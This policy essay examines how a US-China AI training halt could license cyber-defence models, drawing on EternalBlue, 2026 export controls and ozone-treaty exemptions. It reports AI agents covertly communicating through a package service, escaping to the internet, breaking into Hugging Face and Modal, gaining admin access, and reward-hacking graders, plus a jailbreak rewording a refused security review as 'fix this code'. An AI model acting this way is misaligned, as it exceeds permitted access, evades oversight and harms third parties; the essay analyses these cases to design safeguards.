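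EternalBlue, the best-known example of what can go wrong, was an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The Washington Post reported that the agency had used it for more than five years before warning Microsoft. By then the NSA had reason to think someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

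Many organisations had not installed the patch. On 12 May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the NHS trusts in England. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used the same exploit in NotPetya, an attack that the White House estimated had caused $10 billion of damage.

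The NSA would have passed almost any identity check, but it lost control of EternalBlue, an exploit later used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. The agency did not carry out either attack, and an earlier warning would not have helped anyone who ignored the patch. A thief who stole a licensed model from a well-qualified applicant would get something much more useful than one exploit.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report vulnerabilities in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The same rule forbids people to give unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. Later that year, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after one of the company's engineers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source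 software, and the company told Log4j's maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

The ministry can use these reports to warn Chinese companies and press manufacturers for repairs, and it can also share them with other organisations. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that organisations with access to the ministry's database included one that works for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule was probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. Microsoft's suggestion is an inference from timing, but access to the reports does give state hackers an opportunity to exploit flaws before they are repaired.

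### Why each side would doubt the other's licence

Suppose a Chinese manufacturer received a licence and its new model found a serious flaw in one of the company's routers. The company would have to tell the ministry within two days. If the repair took two weeks, the average Anthropic reported for serious open-source flaws, Chinese officials would know about the flaw for about 12 days before anyone could install a patch. American officials would assume Chinese intelligence services knew about it too, even if the manufacturer was honest.

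Chinese officials would have similar doubts about an American agency. The US process allows the government to keep a flaw secret indefinitely, and the NSA, which runs the secretariat, is also one of the main users of such flaws. If the NSA held a training licence, it could truthfully describe its model as a tool for protecting American networks while saving some of the flaws it found for attacks.

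Licensing an American company would not remove the suspicion. The US government was among Astra's first testers, and Anthropic has promised to join a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. The government can also pressure a company that refuses to cooperate. When Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*).

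The two systems differ in that Anthropic refused the Pentagon and challenged the designation in two federal courts, while a Chinese manufacturer has no lawful way to ignore the 48-hour rule. But both governments must consent to a treaty, and each could cite evidence that the other side's "defenders" might supply that side's attackers.

### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026 the US government tried to keep a powerful cyber model away from foreigners. The dispute was over access to finished models, but it is the best available test of using nationality to decide who counts as a defender.

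Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to selected Glasswing partners. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards). At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

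Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

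Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who describes it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its answers into scripts for testing the patches, which took several manual steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

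Beyond those scripts, the administration feared that advanced cyber abilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. The article also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that models at the level of Mythos or above should go through the administration first, so that the government could make sure its own defences were ready.

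On 14 June, security experts led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media counted 126 signatures, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* later put the number at nearly 150. The signatories made several arguments:

- Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", since rival American models and a free Chinese one could do similar work.
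- The jailbreak only allowed people to check code for security problems, which the signatories did not regard as an offensive ability.
- Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and China's government probably had better ones in private, so the controls would hurt defenders more than attackers.
- The government should regulate AI through a democratic process, based on scientific evidence and fair enforcement.

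Anthropic's tests support the first two points. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5, and every model the company tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but Moussouris also thought the work was ordinary defence.

The letter was less convincing about what Mythos 5 could do. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran quoted by SC Media, opposed the controls but criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security startup, pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway because Glasswing was so exclusive. This jailbreak was minor, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find one that unlocked a wide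 range of cyber abilities.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

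In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new request filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models for testing.

### Nationality as a criterion

Nationality failed as a criterion in June partly because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so a rule aimed at foreigners also cut off American defenders. A licensing body could apply a nationality rule more easily, because a developer knows who its employees are. But a ban on foreign staff would exclude many of the researchers that American AI companies depend on, and it wouldn't stop an American employee from stealing the model.

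Foreign ownership is hard to judge too. Shortly before the directive, the White House asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company that had just joined Glasswing, over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic did so immediately. SK Telecom denied having any such ties. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the company had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024. The concern was about its parent, SK Group, whose other businesses have large Chinese interests. Yet SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, had received access in the same expansion of Glasswing.

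Under a treaty, nationality would be an even less useful test of who counts as a defender. The United States and China would lead the coalition in the MIRI draft, and if each could reject foreign applicants as untrustworthy, neither would approve the other's. If each government instead approved only its own applicants, as governments did under the whaling convention, nobody independent would judge them.

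Nationality matters in one respect, because it helps determine which government can force an applicant to cooperate. A licensing body could examine that directly by asking whether any law requires the applicant to hand over its model or the flaws it finds, whether the applicant could refuse in court, and whether outsiders would learn of a secret order. American and Chinese companies would face the same questions, and the answers would raise concerns about both.

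### Comparing the candidates

The organisation that trains a model need not be the one that uses it. Most defenders don't need to train a large model and couldn't afford to, so a licensing body could approve a developer and separately decide who receives the model.

| Candidate | Main argument for | Main argument against | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintainers | They control the code and can repair it | Few have the money or computing power to train a large model | Receive the model |
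| Security firms | They know how to find flaws and test repairs | Some sell exploits or attack services | Receive the model, if their customers are acceptable |
| AI companies | They can train the model | They would profit from any capability spillover | Hold the training licence |
| Civilian agencies | They protect public services | They may share findings with intelligence services | Receive the model, if the law keeps them separate |
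| Intelligence services | They have great expertise and protect state networks | They attack other networks in secret | None under the exemption |
| States with little capacity | They may be badly exposed to attack | They can't train or secure a model alone | Use a shared service |

AI companies are the only realistic applicants for most large training runs, though they have the strongest commercial reason to exaggerate a defensive need. A joint application with software maintainers would help, because the maintainers could say whether they need the model and whether they can keep up with its findings.

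The line between civilian agencies and intelligence services is often unclear. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises hospitals and businesses, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. China's national vulnerability database belongs to an organisation under the Ministry of State Security. Whatever an agency calls itself, a licensing body would have to look at who can see its findings.

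Excluding intelligence services would do little to hinder their defensive staff, who could still run existing models and install patches developed by others. But an intelligence service might still get a licensed model, or details of the flaws the model found, from a company in its own country. The exclusion would therefore need to bar intelligence services from receiving licensed models and their findings, as well as from holding licences.

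States with little capacity have the most to lose from a scheme that considers only who can train. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will need advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities and local governments, but it is starting in the United States. A poorer state would gain little from the right to apply for a licence it could never use. It would need reliable access to someone else's model, but in June the US government's order left foreign users without Fable 5 for more than two weeks, with almost no warning.

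## What conditions would a licence contain?

Once a licensing body had accepted an applicant, it would have to specify what the applicant could do. Article IV of the MIRI draft comes closest to a model for this. Its fourth paragraph lets the technical body authorise exceptions for activities that its head, the Director-General, considers safe. Its examples are medical technology, self-driving vehicles and tests of AI safety. For such an activity, the technical body could allow training above the 10^24 FLOP limit, or presume approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

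An exception would stand unless the United States or China vetoed it, but American and Chinese inspectors would still have to approve each run above 10^22 FLOP in writing. Either government could therefore accept an exception for cyber defence and still block every run above that size.

The paragraph also mentions only the 10^24 limit, not the separate 10^23 limit on post-training, which is the one a cyber developer would most likely want to exceed. The draft defines a training run to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so an exception could probably cover a large post-training run, but negotiators would need to state this explicitly.

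### Could cyber defence qualify?

Scher and colleagues want exceptions for safe AI that serves a specific application. The list of examples is open-ended and doesn't name cyber defence, but they call building defensive technology a noble aim. A model that only repairs known flaws looks a lot like a medical model, because it does one job and people can measure how well it does it.

But while a driving model that exceeds its designers' expectations simply drives better, a repair model that does so may be able to write exploits. Such a repair model would add to the danger in the period Scher and colleagues expect, when AI can already attack critical systems but has not finished securing them.

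Cyber ability could also undermine the agreement, because inspectors would rely on cameras, chip monitors and usage records, which all depend on software. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which discusses a different proposed AI agreement, raises the concern that a state breaking the deal could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for vulnerabilities. It proposes guardrails on AIs worldwide to prevent this.

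The clause could reasonably cover a narrow repair model or one that writes rules for detecting intruders. A general model with strong cyber skills would be much harder to call safe, and a Director-General who tried would probably face a veto. The clause has no safety criteria or expiry date, so a treaty meant to license cyber training would need to state its terms.

### Training that needs no exception

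Even without the clause, a company could do cyber training in runs of up to 10^22 FLOP and, if inspectors approved, post-training of up to 10^23 FLOP. During an approved run, the company would have to give the technical body copies of the partly trained model on request. It could change the training procedure only in small ways that the technical body had approved beforehand.

The draft sets its limits per training run, and neither Article IV nor the definitions specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. A company could train a model in ten runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each and reach almost 10^23 FLOP without telling anyone. A licence's compute limit should apply to all the training that a model and its copies receive.

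### Would new training methods be legal?

Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Governments must monitor some of this research and ban the rest, and the ban also covers teaching and publishing. Research on a specific application stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

A licence would probably allow a company to develop a better test of whether a patch works, but not a reinforcement learning algorithm that made agents better at long tasks of every kind, even if the company used it only for security. Many useful ideas are harder to classify. For example, a company might have an existing model attack each patch and train the repair model on the attacks that succeed. This is a borderline case because the draft counts data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, and using one model to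 find faults in another's work could also improve a model's mathematics.

Even a legal method would have to be on the technical body's approved list before a company could use it above 10^22 FLOP. The company could test it in smaller runs while waiting for approval, but the wait would delay defenders whenever a new kind of flaw required a new kind of training.

Defenders who only run existing models might also be affected. The draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting and anything else that does not change a model's parameters, but according to its commentary, the research ban would need to cover advances in inference too. Negotiators would have to make clear that better tools for finding and fixing flaws remain legal.

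### The break-in at Hugging Face

The accident at OpenAI in July 2026 is the best guide to what a cyber licence must guard against. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how it began two months earlier, when the company started training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many training tasks, the agents had no internet access and no permitted way to communicate, but they could fetch software packages through a shared internal service. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file, and agents gradually came to use the service as a message board. Two weeks later an agent used the service to reach the internet.

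On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic took the service down. The security team rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, but the people in charge did not know what the agents had been using it for. OpenAI then resumed its cyber tests.

One of these was ExploitGym, where a successful exploit reveals a secret. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. By 8 July, agents stuck on the tasks had rebuilt the message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. The agents began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They got into an application hosted by Modal, a cloud company, and then into Hugging Face, using previously unknown flaws and login details exposed online. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research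 clusters.

None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents had already worked out the right secret from published code, but they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it.

OpenAI partly blames the training. During a run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed the systems around their tasks, and the training rewarded some of this cheating. The company had also run the tests without the safeguards it puts on released models or the monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

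Amodei says that similar but less severe accidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system because an outside testing company had set up the test wrongly.

### A model licence

Suppose the licensing body approved the revised plan of the invented company that wanted to repair memory-safety flaws, under which a second existing model would attack the patches during training. The company's licence might look like this, with deadlines and amounts that negotiators could change:

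| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Model | One named model that predates the halt |
| Computation | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in total, including failed and repeated runs |
| Methods and data | Approved methods, a fixed set of tasks, and rewards only for patches |
| Target software | Offline copies, or live systems whose owners have agreed in writing |
| Facility | A single isolated site with no route to the internet |
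| Weights | Encrypted, with the company and the licensing body each holding part of the key |
| Users | Named maintainers and security teams, who use the model remotely |
| Stop tests | After each quarter of the computation, and at once if an agent leaves its test area |
| Disclosure | Flaws go to maintainers no later than to any government; incidents go to the licensing body within 24 hours |
| Expiry | Three months to finish training, one year of use, then destruction |

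### An existing model or a new one

Limiting the licence to an existing model would stop the company from citing defence as a reason to build a new and more capable general model. But existing models have already learned from exploits and malware, and the limit would prevent the company from training a new model on data without them.

The MIRI draft sets a lower compute limit for further training of existing models than for training new ones. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Many are free to download, and the lower limit is meant to stop people from modifying them heavily. A company that needed only a narrow detector might do better to build a small new model, which would require approval but no exception.

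### The computation ceiling

An H100 chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second in the number format that the MIRI draft uses as its standard. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of that speed. One chip then performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day:

990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^19

| Size of run | Days on one H100 | Time on 1,000 H100s |
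|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 290 | 7 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2,900 | 3 days |
| 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the model licence) | 4,700 | Just under 5 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 8 years |

The last row allows comparison with the leading companies. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some considerably less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The figure includes post-training, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

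The licensed run would use about a six-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP. It would be less safe than that suggests, because the compute ceiling applies only to training done under the licence, and the model would keep everything it had learned before.

A ceiling on computation limits how far the company can go beyond its stated aim. But if the company underestimated the computation it needed, the run would end before the model reached the target of repairing 70% of serious flaws, and defenders would have to wait for a new application.

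The licence would also have to specify which computation counts towards the ceiling. Generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning should count, because leaving it out would make a large run look small. Monitoring should not count, because it does not change the model. OpenAI estimates that its new monitors use about 20% as much computation as the activity they watch, and a company that had to fit this under its ceiling would have a reason to monitor less.

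Better training methods would make a fixed ceiling more generous over time. The MIRI draft assumes that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold. At that rate, after a year the licensed amount would achieve what takes almost 10^24 FLOP today. A research ban should slow this, but the licensing body would still need to recalculate the ceiling at every renewal. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use computation to pick out models that need a closer look, then apply other measures such as evaluations. McCandlish likewise thinks rules should consider what a model can do as well as how much computation went into it.

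### Methods and data

Fixing the tasks and the grader in advance would keep the company from adding exploit-writing or general programming to the training once it had its licence. It would also prevent some useful training, since a model rewarded for writing exploits might be better at testing its own patches.

A grader that rewards only patches may still reward break-ins. While investigating the accident, OpenAI found that an agent told to recreate a software package had instead exploited a flaw in its testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward. A repair model could similarly break into the grader and copy the official patch. The licence should therefore require the company to read samples of the agents' work and to exclude any attempt that involved cheating.

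The company would also need to repair a faulty grader quickly, but the MIRI draft would allow only changes that the technical body had approved beforehand. A fairer rule would let the company pause training and fix a grader at any time, as long as it recorded the change and inspectors approved it before training resumed.

### Software that the model may attack

Training mostly involves known flaws in open-source programs, which the company can copy and run on its own machines. Requiring permission for each copy would protect nobody from an attack, and would rule out programs with no maintainer left to ask. Permission matters for live systems, where a mistake could disrupt a hospital or expose private data. Requiring it would leave some of these systems untested, because their owners would refuse or never reply.

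The facility has to make unauthorised targets unreachable, because telling a model to respect permissions is not enough. In July, one OpenAI agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. Some other agents refused to take part.

The licence should also exclude the systems that inspectors use to check compliance with the treaty. Those systems need testing too, but the licensing body could do that itself with an existing model.

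### An isolated facility

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they got out through a shared service that had one. Under the model licence, the site would hold its own copies of every program and package the run needed, and staff would check new material before carrying it in. Each agent would work in a separate area that staff erased afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, another OpenAI model found a signing key left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator login.

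The same rules would have to cover tests, the second model that attacks the patches, and any outside company that helps. The main break-in happened during a test, so a licence that secured only the training run would not have covered it.

OpenAI has made several of these changes. It now more strictly isolates code that models write, and designs its networks so that one compromised machine should not open a path to the internet or other internal systems. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it monitors all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

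This would cost defenders money and slow their work. OpenAI says the changes were very expensive and greatly delayed its research, and a small security company might not be able to afford them. Large AI companies would then hold most of the licences, unless several applicants shared a site.

### Custody of the weights and access to the model

Splitting the key would prevent a thief inside either the company or the licensing body from running the model alone. It would also let the licensing body switch the model off. But if the body's systems failed, or a political dispute paralysed it, defenders could lose the model during an attack.

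The MIRI draft would entitle the technical body to copies of the model, including the final version. This would weaken custody, because each copy of a cyber model is another target for thieves and for the governments whose staff work at the body. Inspectors should instead test the model at the company's site. This would be slower, and they would have to trust equipment they did not own, but they could bring their own test questions.

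Users would access the model through a hosted service that kept records of their work, and they would never receive the weights. These conditions would guard against resale and secret use, but they would exclude some defenders, such as operators of power plants that keep their control systems off the internet, unless the company could review copies of their software at its own site.

Filters on the service would also cause problems. OpenAI warned, according to Axios, that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. Since the licence would limit access to vetted users, the company could filter less strictly than it does for the public and rely more on its records.

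### Tests that stop the run

The MIRI draft lets the technical body pause a run if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but does not define them. A licence should set the limits before the run starts, so that the company cannot argue about them after getting a good result.

An absolute limit would not work well for every applicant. Astra already meets OpenAI's Critical definition, so a limit at that level would forbid any further training of it, however harmless. A better test would compare the model's exploit-writing before and during the run. Suppose that the model can exploit 10 of 100 recent flaws at the start, and that the licence stops the run if the number reaches 15. Even if the model's ability never changed, each check on 100 new flaws would have about a 7% chance of showing 15 or more by luck. Four such checks would have about a 26% chance of stopping the run by mistake.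 Larger tests would be more reliable, but new flaws are scarce. OpenAI's second test of Astra on Chrome used only 20 flaws.

The licensing body would also need to test for capability spillover by measuring the model's performance on unrelated work. It could not use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Some researchers have proposed this measure as a basis for limits on AI progress, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss whatever the licensed training added.

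The checks would have to be quick. On 1,000 H100s, the licensed run would take less than five days, and each quarter of it about 28 hours. A monthly inspection would probably happen after the company had finished training. If training paused for a day at each of the three checks before the end, the run would take more than 50% longer, which is a tolerable delay for a model that defenders might use for a year.

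The tests should also give an agent an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI concluded that the break-in happened partly because its agents kept working on tasks that seemed impossible. It now rewards models for recognising a broken task or stopping safely.

### Reporting flaws and accidents

A licensed model would find flaws that nobody else knew about, and the company could be tempted to sell them or keep them for its government. The licence should require the company to report every confirmed flaw to the software's maintainer, with a tested patch where possible, and forbid any secrecy agreement that would prevent this. The maintainer should learn of the flaw no later than any government does. For a Chinese company reporting a flaw in someone else's product, that could mean telling the maintainer before it told the ministry.

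The licensing body should not receive the technical details of a flaw before a patch is out. Otherwise it would hold a collection of unpatched flaws that intelligence services would want. China's rule on unpublished flaws would probably also stop Chinese companies from sending these details. The company could instead report each flaw's date and severity, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the full technical report. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the report, and it would let inspectors confirm later that the company had not altered the report.

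Maintainers would bear much of the burden, since many already have more reports than they can handle. The company could hold some reports back until the queue shortened, but it would then build up a stock of secret flaws. A safer condition would require the company to search more slowly and pay people to check its reports and help with repairs, though some flaws would then stay undiscovered for longer.

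Accidents need a separate deadline. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were responsible for the break-in. OpenAI did not know this for most of that time. A security alert on 19 July led it to the agents. It connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. A 24-hour deadline that began when OpenAI understood what had happened would have saved very little time.

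The earlier warnings mattered more, because a team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. The licence should therefore require the company to report any unauthorised connection or communication, even if it caused no harm. This would produce many false alarms and some embarrassing disclosures, so the licensing body would have to treat promptly reported incidents more leniently than concealed ones.

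### Expiry and destruction

An end date would force the company to show its model was still useful and would stop an old licence from permitting more capable training as methods improved. The year of use should start when the model passes its final tests, so that delays at the licensing body don't shorten the time defenders have to use it.

When the licence ended, the company would delete the weights, the partly trained copies, and any exploits it had generated, but keep the patches and the training records. The MIRI draft requires old AI chips to be destroyed under supervision, with a certificate. Inspectors could similarly certify that a model had been deleted, but only for the copies they knew about. If someone had stolen a copy, the thief would still have the tool after defenders had given it up.

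A rule that the model must always be destroyed is therefore hard to justify. If the model had become a normal part of software maintenance and had caused no accidents, the licensing body could renew permission to use it without allowing more training. If the company had broken the licence, or defenders had largely stopped using the model, deleting it would do little harm and would give thieves one fewer model to steal.

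## Who would grant licences, and how many?

Even a strict licence would do little to protect a halt if hundreds of developers held one. Each licensed model could be stolen, and developers would learn more about training from each run. A treaty would therefore have to limit the number of licences and specify who grants them.

Negotiators could choose among three arrangements. In the first, each state would license its own developers, which would be quick and would keep company secrets at home. But governments also issued their own permits under the whaling convention, and Japan approved its own whalers. If ten states each licensed three developers, and each developer trained one model, the world would have thirty licensed models without anyone having decided that thirty was acceptable.

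An international body could grant the licences instead. It would see every application and could enforce a limit on the total number, but rival governments would have to agree on each decision. The third option is a single shared laboratory that does all the exempt training. A single site would be easier to inspect, but thieves could also concentrate their efforts on it.

### Two vetoes

The MIRI draft takes the second approach. It gives authority to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, and day-to-day work to the technical body. The main rules are:

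- The council acts only by consensus. If its members disagree, nothing changes.
- Each council member can veto any decision by the technical body.
- The council appoints the technical body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them at any time.
- The council can invite other states to join its discussions, but they get no vote.

If the Director-General allowed an American company to exceed the training ceiling, the Chinese inspector at the site could still refuse to approve the run. The draft sets no deadline for the inspector's decision and doesn't require the inspector to give reasons. The US government could raise a dispute, which China would have to acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. The dispute would then go to the council, which couldn't make a decision without China's agreement.

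If either government vetoes a training run, it stays prohibited, so the vetoes put protecting the halt ahead of helping defenders. But the vetoes also give the two governments a reason to trade approvals. Each might accept the other's weak applications to get its own approved, and the number of licences would then depend on what the two governments wanted for their companies. A Japanese company would need the consent of both governments, and its own government would have no vote.

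The vetoes would also make a licence hard to withdraw. The technical body can order a pause in a training run, but on a literal reading the veto covers that order too, so the United States could block an order to pause an American run. The council would also need consensus to find that a state had broken the agreement, so a member accused of cheating could block the finding. A treaty could avoid this by letting either member suspend any licence on its own, and by making licences lapse unless both members renew them.

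Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement because it reflects who holds power. They argue that no AI agreement would work without both countries, and that neither is likely to join a body that could overrule it on national security. They are probably right, but the treaty could still have the two governments vote on a total for the year and let experts divide it among applicants, which would leave less to bargain over. The ozone treaty has used a similar system for twenty years.

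### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a poisonous gas that kills pests in soil, timber and stored food. It also destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, but governments could ask for exemptions for "critical" uses. An exemption took several steps:

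1. A user, such as a strawberry grower, applied to its own government.
2. The government nominated the uses it considered critical and requested a tonnage for each.
3. A committee of technical experts from many countries reviewed the nominations. It could ask questions, recommend a smaller amount or recommend nothing.
4. The treaty's members decided at their annual meeting how much each country could have for a particular year.
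5. The government issued permits, then reported how much its users had consumed and how much remained in stock.

*Decision IX/6*, published by the UN Environment Programme's Ozone Secretariat, sets the criteria for exempting a use of methyl bromide. The government had to conclude that going without the chemical would significantly disrupt a market and that users had no feasible alternative. It also had to show that users were keeping consumption and emissions as low as they could, that existing stocks would not meet the need, and that someone was working on a replacement.

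The experts checked all of this except the market disruption, which they left to the government's judgement. They also had standard figures for how much gas a job should take per square metre. If a grower planned to exceed them, or to leave out the plastic film that holds the gas in the soil, the experts normally reduced the amount unless the government could justify it.

The approved amounts for 2025 come from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*. The other approved amounts come from *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) by the treaty's expert advisers, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel.

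| Year | Developed countries (tonnes) | Developing countries (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2007 | 9,161 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2009 | 5,255 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2011 | 2,343 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2013 | 611 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2015 | 412 | 333 |
| 2017 | 35 | 255 |
| 2019 | 34 | 82 |
| 2021 | 34 | 36 |
| 2023 | 34 | 19 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 |
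| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 |

The last exemption was for one strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where, to protect groundwater, the provincial government had ruled out the main chemical alternatives. The grower planned to move to soilless indoor production, and Canada promised not to apply for 2026. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms that no country applied in 2026.

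The exemptions shrank mainly because governments asked for less each year as growers adopted alternatives, and outside review explains only part of the fall. Developed countries asked for 18,704 tonnes for 2005 and received 14% less. For 2011 they received 20% less than they asked for, and for 2014 they received the full amount. The prospect of review may also have discouraged inflated requests, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

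The rule about existing stocks was less effective. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, yet the treaty's members approved 9,553 tonnes for the United States for 2005. The stocks were private property, and the owners may have intended some of them for other uses. In a training halt, existing models would be the equivalent of existing stocks, and a licensing body could apply the rule more strictly because many users can share a model without using it up.

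The procedure was also slow. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information* put each American round at up to three years. That may suit a farmer who fumigates the same field every year, but a defender facing a new kind of attack couldn't wait that long to start a five-day training run.

### The exemption that did not shrink

The Montreal Protocol has a second exemption for methyl bromide, which covers quarantine and pre-shipment treatment to kill pests in goods that cross borders. Countries may use unlimited amounts for these purposes, and they don't have to nominate the uses or show that they have no alternative.

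In 2024 they reported consuming about 8,000 tonnes this way, about two thousand times the amount approved for critical uses. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) says quarantine use has been roughly stable at about 10,000 tons a year for over 25 years. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel considers several alternatives for pre-shipment treatment safer and at least as effective.

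The category also came to include uses that other countries had given up. The United States is the only country that counts fumigating soil for nursery crops as quarantine. Other countries required growers to have a critical-use exemption for this fumigation, and phased it out. American use was as high as 1,476 tonnes in 2009.

The comparison between the two exemptions is useful but imperfect. Importing countries often require fumigation, so exporters can't always choose another method, and NAPPO notes that trade grew while consumption stayed level. But New Zealand cut its quarantine use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024 after tightening its rules. It partly did so by recapturing the gas and using other treatments, and partly by having some timber fumigated on arrival in India instead. Much of the remaining use elsewhere may therefore be avoidable.

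A blanket treaty exemption for "defensive cyber training" would resemble the quarantine exemption. Developers would have a strong incentive to describe other work as defensive, and they would not have to show each year that they still needed the exemption.

### Nerve agents in small quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines its test of purpose with fixed limits on the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no use except as weapons. For permitted purposes, a state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total and acquire no more than one tonne a year.

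Each state may have one "single small-scale facility", where most production must take place. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. One other site in the country may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. Other sites may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research or medicine, and laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for those purposes need not declare it.

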